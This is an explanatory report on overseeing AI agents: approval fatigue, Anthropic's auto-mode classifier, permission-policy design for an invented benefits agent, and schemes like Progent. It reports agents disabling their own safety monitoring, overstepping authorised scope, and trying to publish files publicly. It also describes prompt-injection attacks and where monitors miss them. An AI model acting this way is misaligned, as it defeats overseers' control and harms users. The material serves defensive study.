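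Approving actions one by one requires too many prompts. If the benefits agent asked before each of seven steps, 200 requests a day would produce 1,400 prompts. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), problems with user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking them first, to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Some reports involved both problems. The decline in attention that follows many such prompts is called approval fatigue.

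### Handing approval to software

Anthropic's answer is "auto mode", in which a classifier, a language model, approves or blocks actions instead of the user. Some actions skip the classifier, such as searching files or editing them inside the project folder, where the user can review the changes later. Everything else, including commands and web requests, goes through a quick check that leans towards blocking. If that check flags an action, the model reasons about it before making a final decision.

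The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decisions. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions again.

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers. By 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the company's evidence for the change.

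### Anthropic's evidence

Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click without reading. Like any low override rate, it could also mean that most commands were safe. A more revealing figure is that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

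To find out what users miss, Anthropic commissioned what amounts to a large seeded-fault test. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. They knew that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. (Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.) The testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The published figures give this breakdown:

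| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command had needed approval from both, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier stopped alone.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the command was randomized, so the testers who saw it late may have been people who clicked quickly throughout.

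Anthropic was testing its own product, and a classifier will do well if the test commands resemble those it was built to catch. The testers were also not working on their own projects. Programmers might look harder at a command that could delete their own work, though the testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual. These differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of 800 to 6. The lack of a false-block rate for the trial is a more serious omission. In earlier tests, Anthropic found that the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, which is reassuring for work of that kind.

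Anthropic also re-examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the trial. Flagged sessions are not a random sample, and users chose which mode to use, so they may have used manual approval for riskier tasks. The flagging could also favour auto mode, because if the safety systems flag dangerous attempts that the classifier then blocks, they add harmless sessions to the auto mode group and lower its rate. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions or say how often the grading model agreed with human graders.

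Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier against deliberate attacks. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Anthropic cautions that these attacks were synthetic and that the figure does not measure the miss rate in ordinary use.

The software developer Simon Willison accepts that automated approval is better than constantly asking people to click "OK". But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he asks for more independent confirmation that it can resist attackers. He would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

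### Independent tests

Independent researchers have found much higher miss rates on tasks where the user's instructions are ambiguous. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the goal was clear but its limits were not. For example, a user might ask for old files to be deleted without saying whose. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the researchers assumed the user had authorised. One reason was that the classifier never checks edits inside the project folder, which made up 36.8% of all the actions that changed something. Of the actions it did check, it missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones.

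Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. The products' automated checkers approved 54% to 93% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked 10% to 37% of the permitted ones. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that put the action out of scope appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had looked up.

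The researchers then added one statement of the agent's limits to each request, for example that the agent may delete only files belonging to a particular person and project. On the same actions, the checkers' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and their false-block rates fell to 2–3%. Switching to a stronger model did not reliably help. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

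The results for Claude Code vary enormously with the kind of action tested:

| Actions tested | Share that auto mode wrongly allowed |
|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous commands in Anthropic's trial | 11% |
| 52 real actions by Claude that went beyond what Anthropic's staff wanted | 17% |
| Ambiguous tasks, Ji and colleagues | 81% |
| Ambiguous tasks, Yang and colleagues | 42–67% over three runs |
| The same actions with limits stated, Yang and colleagues | 8% |

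The last two rows rest on only 24 actions, and both independent studies used deliberately ambiguous tasks, so their rates don't apply to everyday work. But the results show a real weakness in classifiers, which can recognise that wiping a database is dangerous but can't enforce a limit that nobody has specified. The user often knows that limit. In the benefits office, an instruction to "help claimants who can't wait" doesn't settle whether the agent may pay someone who received an emergency payment last week, though a caseworker would probably know.

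Neither study had people review the same actions, so neither shows that people would have done better. Yang and colleagues also took their statements from the answer key, so the statements covered every limit, including some that real users would forget.

### Better prompts for people

People can do much better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's trial. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant that took 18 actions over an imaginary day, including seven that went beyond the assigned task. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach.

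Several differences could explain the higher rate. There were only 18 prompts, they described each action in plain language, and more than a third concerned overreach. The actions also differed. Only 21% of these participants let the assistant announce publicly that they were travelling, but 88% let it phone the airport to confirm a flight. Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes, because users are entitled to accept help they didn't ask for.

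A separate group in Yan's experiment received only ten prompts, because a model had approved eight harmless actions in advance. The ten included all seven cases of overreach, yet this group blocked 53.9% of them, no more than the people who saw all 18 prompts. Showing people fewer prompts therefore doesn't guarantee that they will block more overreach, though 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

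An approval prompt that shows only the next action can also hide a problem created in earlier steps. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called "report". The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, but the agent filled the file with the raw invoices several steps earlier, and the user can't tell this from the next action alone.

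Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests. With a conventional prompt, the volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. This fell to 43.3% when the prompt gave the exact details of the action, and to 32.5% when it also showed the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps. It fell to 24.2% when the screen organised the same facts around the action's consequence, for example by stating that an attachment came from raw invoices. The difference between the last two versions could be due to chance. With the consequence screen, volunteers also approved fewer legitimate requests than with the conventional prompt (85.8% compared with 91.7%) and took longer to decide (a median of 33 seconds compared with 16).

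### Agents that wear down their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents reduce people's ability to oversee them, or, in their phrase, that "oversight degrades the overseer". The user of an agent has to supervise its work while finishing a task of her own. She can't keep up with everything it produces, so she falls back on shortcuts, such as approving whatever sounds fluent. They also expect her skills to fade, as Bainbridge did.

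Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage could spread to the agent, because developers may treat approvals as evidence of success and train later versions on them. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training could favour confident summaries that discourage scrutiny. They present this feedback loop as a risk and do not claim to have observed it. The falling block rate in Anthropic's trial fits their account of fatigue within a session, but the trial provides no evidence about loss of skill over months.

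Their remedies divide the work between the companies that develop agents and the organisations that use them. Developers should:

- add friction at important moments, for example by asking the user what assumption her approval rests on;
- specify in advance what the agent may do without asking;
- group related actions so that the user can review them together;
- leave checks that need no judgement to software;
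- watch for signs of fading attention, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same.

Their advice to organisations, which includes breaks, rotation and regular work without AI, largely matches the EDPS's. They add that nobody should give an approval they benefit from, and that a reviewer who misses seeded faults should get a break or more training. They acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data for other purposes. Because it is a position paper, their work does not test whether the measures as a whole are effective.

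One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while following a plan in progress.

### Where the two approaches conflict

Anthropic and Mitchell and colleagues agree that people approve too much without thinking. Anthropic's solution is to stop asking people for routine approvals, while Mitchell and colleagues want to make people better at giving them. Anthropic's trial doesn't show which approach works better, because it compared the classifier with the kind of prompt that Mitchell and colleagues criticise. A fairer test would compare the classifier with rested reviewers who saw few prompts and could tell what each action would do. The classifier would probably still do better on plainly dangerous commands.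 In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people using the best screen approved 24% of unsafe requests, even though sessions were short and half of all requests were unsafe.

Friction is practical only when prompts are rare. At 16 seconds each, the benefits agent's 1,400 daily prompts would take a caseworker more than six hours. At 33 seconds, they would take almost 13. If the agent asked only once per request, just before sending the money, its 200 daily prompts would take less than two hours even at 33 seconds each. The times per prompt come from volunteers doing other tasks, so these totals are only a rough guide. The friction that Mitchell and colleagues recommend therefore requires something else to handle the routine steps.

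Handing over the routine steps creates a problem that Anthropic's figures don't cover. A user who has seen no prompts for two hours may have to take over after the classifier blocks three actions in a row. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, she must then judge a difficult situation without having followed how it arose.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether an automated check should decide what the user has authorised. Mitchell and colleagues would limit such checks to matters that need no judgement, whereas Anthropic's classifier has to interpret the user's words. The evidence supports Mitchell and colleagues on this point. When Anthropic examined the classifier's misses, it found that the classifier had usually recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, it took a request to "clean up" some proposed changes as permission to overwrite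 the project's history. The independent studies found the same weakness on a larger scale.

Both approaches still allow for asking people a few well-chosen questions. Anthropic recommends careful human review, rather than reliance on auto mode, for high-stakes changes to live systems. Hossain and colleagues suggest that software should block clear violations and people should decide when evidence is missing. They tested only the software, which also blocked uncertain cases. In 120 simulated runs with each of two agents, it reduced the number of runs in which the agent did something forbidden from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other.

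In the benefits office, software could let the agent look up records without asking and could block any payment above the legal maximum. The agent would ask the caseworker only about unclear cases, such as when two claimants had the same name and it could not tell which one had written. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts also show whether an action can be undone. That would matter here because the office might not recover a payment sent to the wrong person.

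### Reviewing a plan instead of a command

Users' willingness to reject plans suggests that it is better to ask them to judge a plan than each command. A plan is written in ordinary language, while users may be unable to read a command even if they want to check it. Users also see the plan before the agent has done anything, when it is easy to change, and one plan usually covers many commands.

But the 39% rejection rate doesn't measure how many errors people catch. A user may reject a sound plan because she prefers another approach or has thought of something to add. To compare the two kinds of review properly, researchers would have to plant dangerous steps in plans, just as Anthropic's vendor planted them in prompts.

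A few checks during the work can also help. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 48 people supervised agents on tasks with many steps. In one version they checked only the final result, and in the other the agent also stopped for checks at points chosen to minimise the total time spent checking, finding mistakes and redoing work. The added stops cut the time per task by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred them. The experiment measured time and preference, not harm, but it shows that interruptions can save more time than they take when a mistake would spoil all the later work.

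Plans can also give people too much confidence. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the same company. Many worked hard on plans so that they would have less to review afterwards, and they rarely watched the agent work. Some treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent then did. One developer looked only at the plan and did not care what happened in between.

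That shortcut fails if the agent departs from its plan, and even an agent that follows the plan must decide what the plan leaves out. The developers said that agents often miss requirements that a person would take for granted, such as security. Plans also seldom include instructions for when a step fails. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the classifier blocked the attempt. A reviewer would have had no reason to reject a plan to "upload the report."

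Suppose the benefits agent proposes to check a claimant's record, confirm that the claimant has received no emergency payment in the past 30 days, and send €150. A caseworker can judge that plan in seconds, but it leaves out which account the money will go to and what the agent will do if that account is closed. She could add that the agent may pay only the account on file and must stop if the payment fails. Software could then compare each action with the approved plan and alert her only if the agent departs from it. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that writing down such limits would help both the agent and the software that checks it.

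## Writing policy constraints for an AI agent

A policy constraint is a rule set in advance about what an AI agent may do. An organisation can teach the rule to the agent's model, have separate software check each action against it, or withhold the credential (the password or digital key) needed for the forbidden action. These methods offer different guarantees, and a careful policy uses all of them.

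### Teaching, checking and withholding

Developers teach a model rules through training and through the instructions they give it before a task. Microsoft AI released a draft set of such rules, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, for public consultation in September 2026. The 37-page draft is due to guide the development of Microsoft's models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, calls it a constitution of sorts (Reuters, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). THE Journal reported in September that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires models to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

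Rules that a model learns in training can apply in situations their drafters never imagined. A model that has learned to stop at a restriction rather than get around it may stop even at one that nobody listed. But training only makes the right behaviour more likely. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A rule enforced outside the model does not depend on how the model interprets its instructions.

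The natural place to enforce such a rule is the tool call, when the agent asks other software to do something. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that software should check authority at every call, because a broad permission granted at the start doesn't establish that the user wanted a particular action. The check can guarantee that no forbidden call goes through, but only if every route to the payment system passes through it. It also can't assess anything the rules leave out, such as whether a claimant needed the €150 that the invented benefits agent sent to the right account.

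| Method | Example from the benefits office | What it guarantees | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teach the model | The agent's instructions tell it to refer doubtful cases to a caseworker | Nothing, though good behaviour becomes more likely | The agent misreads the rule, or a hidden instruction displaces it |
| Check each tool call | Software refuses any payment above €200 | No larger payment gets through the checked route | The harm falls within the rules, or another route avoids the check |
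| Withhold the credential | The agent has no login for the bank-details system | The agent cannot use that login, even if the other rules contain mistakes | Another tool holds the login and acts on the agent's request |

The last failure, which security researchers call the confused deputy problem, is easy to overlook. Suppose the tool that writes notes in claimants' files logs in with an administrator's account. The agent has no login of its own for changing bank details, but it might be able to get the note-writing tool to change them.

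### Building the policy

Policies of this kind rest on least privilege, the principle that a person or program should hold only the permissions its present task needs. The idea dates from the 1970s. Official guidance in Singapore and China now recommends it for AI agents, though it is not yet a binding rule. For the benefits office, applying it would involve eight steps:

1. List every tool the agent can call, including any that came bundled with other software. A forgotten tool is a permission that nobody decided to grant.
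2. Sort the actions by whether the office can undo them, how many people they can affect and how much is at stake.
3. Deny by default, so that the software blocks any action the policy doesn't mention.
4. Mark each listed action "allow", "ask" or "deny". Each "ask" needs a person to answer it and a deadline.
5. Limit the arguments of each call (such as the amount and the account), the totals over time and the rate. If 200 requests arrive over eight hours, a limit of 30 payments an hour leaves room for normal work, and at €200 each it caps an hour's losses at €6,000.
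6. Give any sub-agent, a helper that the main agent starts, only the permissions its part of the task needs, and count its spending towards the same totals. Otherwise ten helpers with their own daily limits of €20,000 could spend €200,000.
7. Log every call, including refused ones, and record who approved what, when and why.
8. Provide a stop that works without the agent's cooperation, for example by cancelling its payment credential.

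*AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, sorts actions similarly. The agent takes low-risk, reversible actions unattended, takes medium-risk ones with the operator's knowledge, and needs approval for high-risk or irreversible ones. Under this scheme every emergency payment would need approval, because the office may never recover money it has sent. The office might reasonably depart from the scheme for small sums, since waiting could leave a claimant without shelter for a night.

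| Action | Can the office undo it? | Reach and value | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the current claimant's file | No, but the agent needs it | One person's private data | Allow |
| Read anyone else's file | No | Every claimant's private data | Deny |
| Write a note in the current file | Yes | One person | Allow |
| Pay up to €200 to the account on file | Probably not | One person, from a shared fund | Allow, within limits |
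| Pay someone who has already reached the limit | Probably not | One person, from a shared fund | Ask |
| Change bank details | Yes, but not the payments that follow | All of one person's future benefits | Deny |

AWS also warns that agents can stall indefinitely when nobody is available to approve a request. It suggests passing the request to a second reviewer after a time limit, or using a safe default. Refusing an emergency payment by default would protect the fund but could harm the claimant, so the office should choose the second reviewer.

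### The policy for the emergency-payment agent

A first version of the policy might look like this, in pseudocode:

```
DEFAULT deny

ALLOW read_file(person)
    if person == case.claimant

ALLOW write_note(person, text)
    if person == case.claimant

ALLOW refer_to_caseworker(reason)

ALLOW pay(person, amount, account)
    if person == case.claimant
    and account == account_on_file(person)
    and amount > 0
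    and amount <= 200
    and paid_today() + amount <= 20000

DENY change_bank_details(anyone)
```

The office's own software has to set `case.claimant` when a claimant logs in and makes a request. If the agent could set it, the agent could open any file by declaring the person it concerns to be the current claimant. The line `amount > 0` is needed because a "payment" of minus €5,000 might otherwise lower the day's total and make room for more spending. The final rule repeats the default as a safeguard in case someone later adds a broad permission by mistake. This safeguard works only if the software applies "deny" rules before "allow" rules.

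The daily limit covers 133 payments of €150. If more than 133 of the day's 200 requests deserve a payment, the agent would refer the rest to caseworkers, who can pay from their own system, where the limit doesn't apply.

This policy has a serious flaw, because it checks each payment as if the claimant had never received another. Suppose the payment system is slow to respond, and the agent concludes that a €200 payment failed and sends it again. The second payment is for the current claimant, goes to the account on file and does not exceed €200, so it passes, and so would a third. The agent could pay one person 100 times a day before reaching the daily limit. Over 30 days, that claimant could receive €600,000 without the agent breaking a rule.

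The repair is a cumulative limit for each claimant:

```
ALLOW pay(person, amount, account)
    if person == case.claimant
    and account == account_on_file(person)
    and amount > 0
    and amount <= 200
    and paid_today() + amount <= 20000
    and payments_in_last_hour() < 30
    and paid_to(person, last_30_days) + amount <= 200

ASK caseworker about pay(person, amount, account)
    if every condition above holds except the last
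```

The software must take these totals from the payment records, not the agent's memory, and include payments made by staff and sub-agents. It must also reserve the money before sending it. Otherwise, two simultaneous calls could both go through because the records would show no earlier payment to the claimant.

Even the repaired policy would allow €200 payments to 100 different people who did not need them. The office would probably also want a monthly cap on total payments, so that permitted payments could not empty the emergency fund early. Limits like these are easy to leave out. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on how agents get permission to act, and name "aggregation bounds", limits on what many permitted actions can add up to, as one of the main unresolved gaps.

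### Permissions that change with the task

The benefits agent does one job, so one policy can serve every request. A general-purpose assistant is harder to constrain. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store their projects. One common kind of access token lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project its user can reach. It needs only two tools, both read-only, to summarise the open issues in one project. Researchers have reported that a malicious instruction in a public project could lead such an agent to publish its user's private code. A token limited to reading one project would have prevented this, but the user's next task might be to repair the code, which that token would not allow.

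In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) have a language model write a policy for each task and ordinary software enforce it. The rules are symbolic, meaning software can evaluate them exactly. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on its arguments, such as an exact value, a maximum or a text pattern. The software applies the "forbid" rules first, then the "allow" rules, and blocks any call that matches neither. It normally tells the agent why it blocked the call, so the agent can try something else. No language model takes part in the check, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result.

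The policy can change during the task. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. At first, the policy only allows the agent to search for that email. One item on the list is to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a messaging service, so the policy-writing model proposes adding the tools for this. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model limits posting to that name. But one of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. This kind of attack, called prompt injection, might lead the model to propose permission for that too.

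Progent therefore compares the old and new policies before a change takes effect. A solver, a program that can prove whether a logical statement holds in every case, checks whether the new policy allows only tool calls that the old one already allowed. If so, the change takes effect at once. If not, it needs approval, either from a person or under a setting chosen beforehand, so a hidden instruction cannot widen the agent's permissions without approval.

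Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel, Slack and office tasks while attackers plant instructions in the material the agents read. Both the agent and the policy writer used GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, with ten kinds of agent, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. These results assume a careless user who approves every expansion. When a security-conscious reviewer checked the first policy and every expansion, no AgentDojo attack succeeded. Most of the protection came from the first policy, which the model wrote before the agent had read anything an attacker could alter. That policy alone cut the success rate to 2.5%.

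The tests also suggest that taught and enforced rules work well together. Against an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4, which its developer had already trained to resist such attacks, 6.8% of them succeeded. Adding Progent reduced the rate to 0.5%.

It is less clear how often Progent blocks legitimate actions. Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it, but they do not count the legitimate actions it blocked. Its rules also check only the arguments of the current call, so they could not express the benefits agent's 30-day limit. The payment tool would have to enforce that limit.

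Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, counted the tasks that lost a permission they needed. Task-based scoping fixes an agent's permissions before the task begins. The agent receives a permission only if its department may hold it, a classifier predicts from the task's description that the task needs it, and no rule forbids combining it with another permission. Noyan used 600 synthetic tasks from an imaginary company, each labelled with which of 15 permissions it needed, and trained a small language model on 500 of them and tested it on the other 100. Each permission counted for one to three points of exposure, depending on its risk, and the baseline was an agent that always held all 15.

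| What limited the permissions | Exposure removed | Tasks that lost a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Department limits alone | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier alone | 84.2% | 21% |
| Both | 84.4% | 23% |
| Both, plus bans on combinations with no exceptions | 85.0% | 28% |

The exposure figures include needed permissions that the system wrongly removed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. Noyan had decided beforehand that a company could realistically use the design only if it met two conditions. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lose a needed permission, and precision (roughly the share of granted permissions that tasks needed) had to average at least 0.90. No version met both.

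The bans covered pairs of actions, such as reading the database and making web requests. When Noyan added exceptions for departments whose work requires both, the bans never took effect behind the classifier. Noyan then removed the classifier to see what the bans would do if an attacker got past it. They cut exposure by 11.5% to 13.6% in three of the six departments, but blocked 6% of legitimate tasks in engineering, 22% in security and 31% in data analysis. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 would never have used both actions in a banned pair. Blocking an agent only when it tries the second action should let those 56 tasks through, though Noyan did not test this.

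If the benefits agent lost a needed permission as often as the combined system did, 46 of its 200 daily requests would stall or go to a caseworker. Another problem is that the classifier relies on the task's description, which the claimant writes at the benefits office. For an agent with one narrow job, a policy written by hand is probably better.

### Harmless permissions that combine

Least privilege limits each agent's permissions separately, but harm can come from how different agents' permissions combine, even when none looks excessive on its own. Suppose the office adds an intake agent that reads claimants' letters and writes notes in their files. The intake agent cannot pay anyone, but the payment agent reads those notes, so a note saying "caseworker confirms homeless tonight" could trigger a payment.

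Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that organisations should limit autonomy as well as privilege. On this view, an agent's effective autonomy includes whatever the agents it can influence may do. Parisel arranges an organisation's systems as a tree, with departments as its main branches. The distance between any two systems is 2 to the power −(2*D* + 1), where *D* is the depth of the lowest branch containing both. This distance is 0.5 for systems in different departments, where *D* = 0, and at most 0.125 for systems in the same department, where *D* is 1 or more. A multiplier between 1 and 2 increases the distance for sensitive systems.

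One agent counts as influencing another if it can communicate with the other or write something the other reads, provided that the greatest distance between the systems involved reaches a threshold the organisation chooses. With a threshold of 0.5, all links between departments count, and no others do. If claimants' files belong to the claims department and payment records to finance, the intake agent's link to the payment agent would count. The office could then require a caseworker to confirm any note that leads to a payment.

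Parisel presents least autonomy as a complement to least privilege. The method flags arrangements for someone to examine, and a link on the map is not evidence that one agent has steered another. Parisel illustrates the method with an example but does not test it on a real organisation, so it is unclear how many false alarms it would raise. There could be many, because the method treats every channel between agents as running in both directions.

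Permissions can also combine within a single agent. Parkinson and colleagues adopt a rule from Meta that an agent should not have all three of the following in one session: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change something. The benefits agent has all three, because it reads messages from the public, opens private files and sends money. A strict version of the rule would require a person to approve every payment.

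The alternative is to split the work between two agents. The first could read the message and fill in a form with fixed choices, such as "rent due" and an amount. The second, in a new session, would see only the form and a few fields from the official record, and would make the payment. The form would have no free text that could carry a hidden instruction from the message to the second agent. But the instruction could influence which choices the first agent selects, so the payment limits would still be necessary.

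### Cases that the rules did not foresee

Denying by default blocks unforeseen actions, but a permitted action can still do harm in unforeseen circumstances. Suppose a claimant asks for emergency money because she has fled a violent partner who controls the account on file. The policy allows a payment to that account and forbids any change to it. This rule protects most claimants from theft, but in her case it would send the money to her partner.

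No list of conditions will cover every such case. Progent has the same limitation, since Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that use only the permissions a task needs. Taught rules are valuable here because a model can recognise from the message that the account is unsafe, and the policy always lets it refer a case to a caseworker. The office should train or instruct the agent to refer cases generously, but should not rely on that training to keep payments within limits.

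If the log shows that the software often blocks the same legitimate action, the rule is probably too tight, though the office should ask for good evidence before loosening it.

### When a model writes the rules

Language models often misjudge which permissions a task needs. In Noyan's test, Claude Haiku 4.5, given six examples to learn from, granted at least one unnecessary permission in 42% of tasks and withheld a necessary one in 11%. The small specialised model granted unnecessary permissions less often (23%) but withheld necessary ones more often (21%). Agents also tend to use more authority than they need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 544 scenarios in which six of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time when a less privileged one would have been enough.

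Progent's solver only partly solves this problem, because it can prove that a new policy permits more than the old one but cannot determine whether the first policy was too permissive. Shi and colleagues therefore let an organisation add a fixed, handwritten policy that takes priority over anything the model writes. In the benefits office, this policy would include the ban on changing bank details, so the model could adjust minor permissions but not lift the ban.

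Noyan tried something similar by using a fixed list instead of the classifier to decide one permission, sending email outside the company. In this trial version, the share of tasks losing a needed permission fell from 21% to 18%, and precision rose from 0.915 to 0.940. Noyan attributes many of the remaining errors to permissions that are too broad. Permission to read the database accounted for a quarter of all unnecessary grants, partly because it covered both harmless and sensitive records. Splitting that permission might fix the problem, but a better classifier would not. The benefits policy already makes this kind of split by separating the current claimant's file from everyone else's.

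### Tight rules and extra prompts

Tighter rules make an agent ask for permission more often, which can cause approval fatigue. Progent limits this by prompting the user only when a policy change expands the agent's permissions, which was the case for 6% of changes on AgentDojo. The benefits policy requires approval only for claimants who would go over the 30-day limit. If one request in ten came from such a claimant, a caseworker would see 20 prompts a day instead of 200.

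Parkinson and colleagues propose a more flexible arrangement, which they call elastic least privilege. An agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can borrow others for a limited time, within an "envelope" set by its owner. Borrowing draws on a budget that refills steadily. A "ceiling" forbids dangerous combinations of permissions, however much budget remains. The agent can see how much of the budget each permission uses, so it has a reason to choose the one that uses less and return it early. It needs to ask a person only when the budget cannot cover a request that the envelope and ceiling allow.

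The price per minute of a borrowed permission is *w* × *h* × *s*. The factor *w* represents the permission's power and is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises with repeated requests. The factor *s* is 1 / (1 − *φ*), where *φ* is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already contains. If an agent has two of the three properties in Meta's rule, *φ* is 2/3 and *s* is 3, which triples the price of every borrowed permission.

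In a simulated example, a coding agent with a budget of 600 units, refilling at 5 a minute, reads a hidden instruction to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent starts asking to read one private project a minute. Access to the first uses about 3.5 units a minute (1 × 1.16 × 3), but by the eighth the total has reached 49.3 units a minute, and the budget cannot cover a ninth. The system then sends the owner a request for the ninth project and adds the next 21 to it. The owner sees one request for access to 22 private projects during a task that was only meant to summarise public issues, which is easier to recognise as an attack than 22 separate prompts. About ten minutes later the budget runs out and the agent loses access to all eight projects. The ceiling blocks every attempt to publish the code, whatever the budget.

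An agent cannot get a larger budget by starting sub-agents, because they share their parent's budget. Splitting a large request into small ones does not help either, because the price depends on everything the agent holds and rises with each request.

The scheme is still a concept. Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers for illustration, and say that nobody yet knows whether agents would respond to the prices. An attacker could also exhaust the budget to stop legitimate work. The budget limits how much authority an agent holds and for how long, but it does not necessarily limit harm, because private data can leak in seconds. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend that irreversible actions come under the ceiling or need approval each time.

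In the benefits office, elastic privilege would suit reading files better than making payments. When two people claim as a couple, the agent might get access to a partner's file for ten minutes, and give it up as soon as it had checked their income. A payment takes only a moment, so limiting how long the agent has permission to pay would offer little protection. Fixed limits on amounts and totals would protect the fund better, with a caseworker deciding the exceptions.

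## Deciding when to give an agent more autonomy

The invented benefits office has a policy that lets the agent pay up to €200 without asking anyone, but the office need not allow this from the first day. It could start by having a caseworker check every payment within the policy's limits, and stop the checks only when it has evidence that the agent pays the right people. It would repeat this process for each new kind of action, because a good record on small payments is no evidence that the agent can judge whether two claimants live as a couple.

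### Levels of autonomy

Engineers have sorted automation into levels for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. Their five levels are defined by the user's role. An operator directs the work, a collaborator shares it, and a consultant gives advice when the agent asks. An approver only resolves problems and signs off on consequential actions, and an observer can only switch the agent off.

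Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit evidence that the agent stays at or below that level, and the certifier would run its own tests. A new tool or setting could invalidate the certificate. Testers could estimate an agent's level by running it alone and then adding help until it succeeds often enough. This method would not measure how much harm the agent does when it fails.

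The office needs to set the benefits agent's level of autonomy separately for each kind of action. The agent can read the current claimant's file without approval, may need approval to make a payment, and is never allowed to change bank details.

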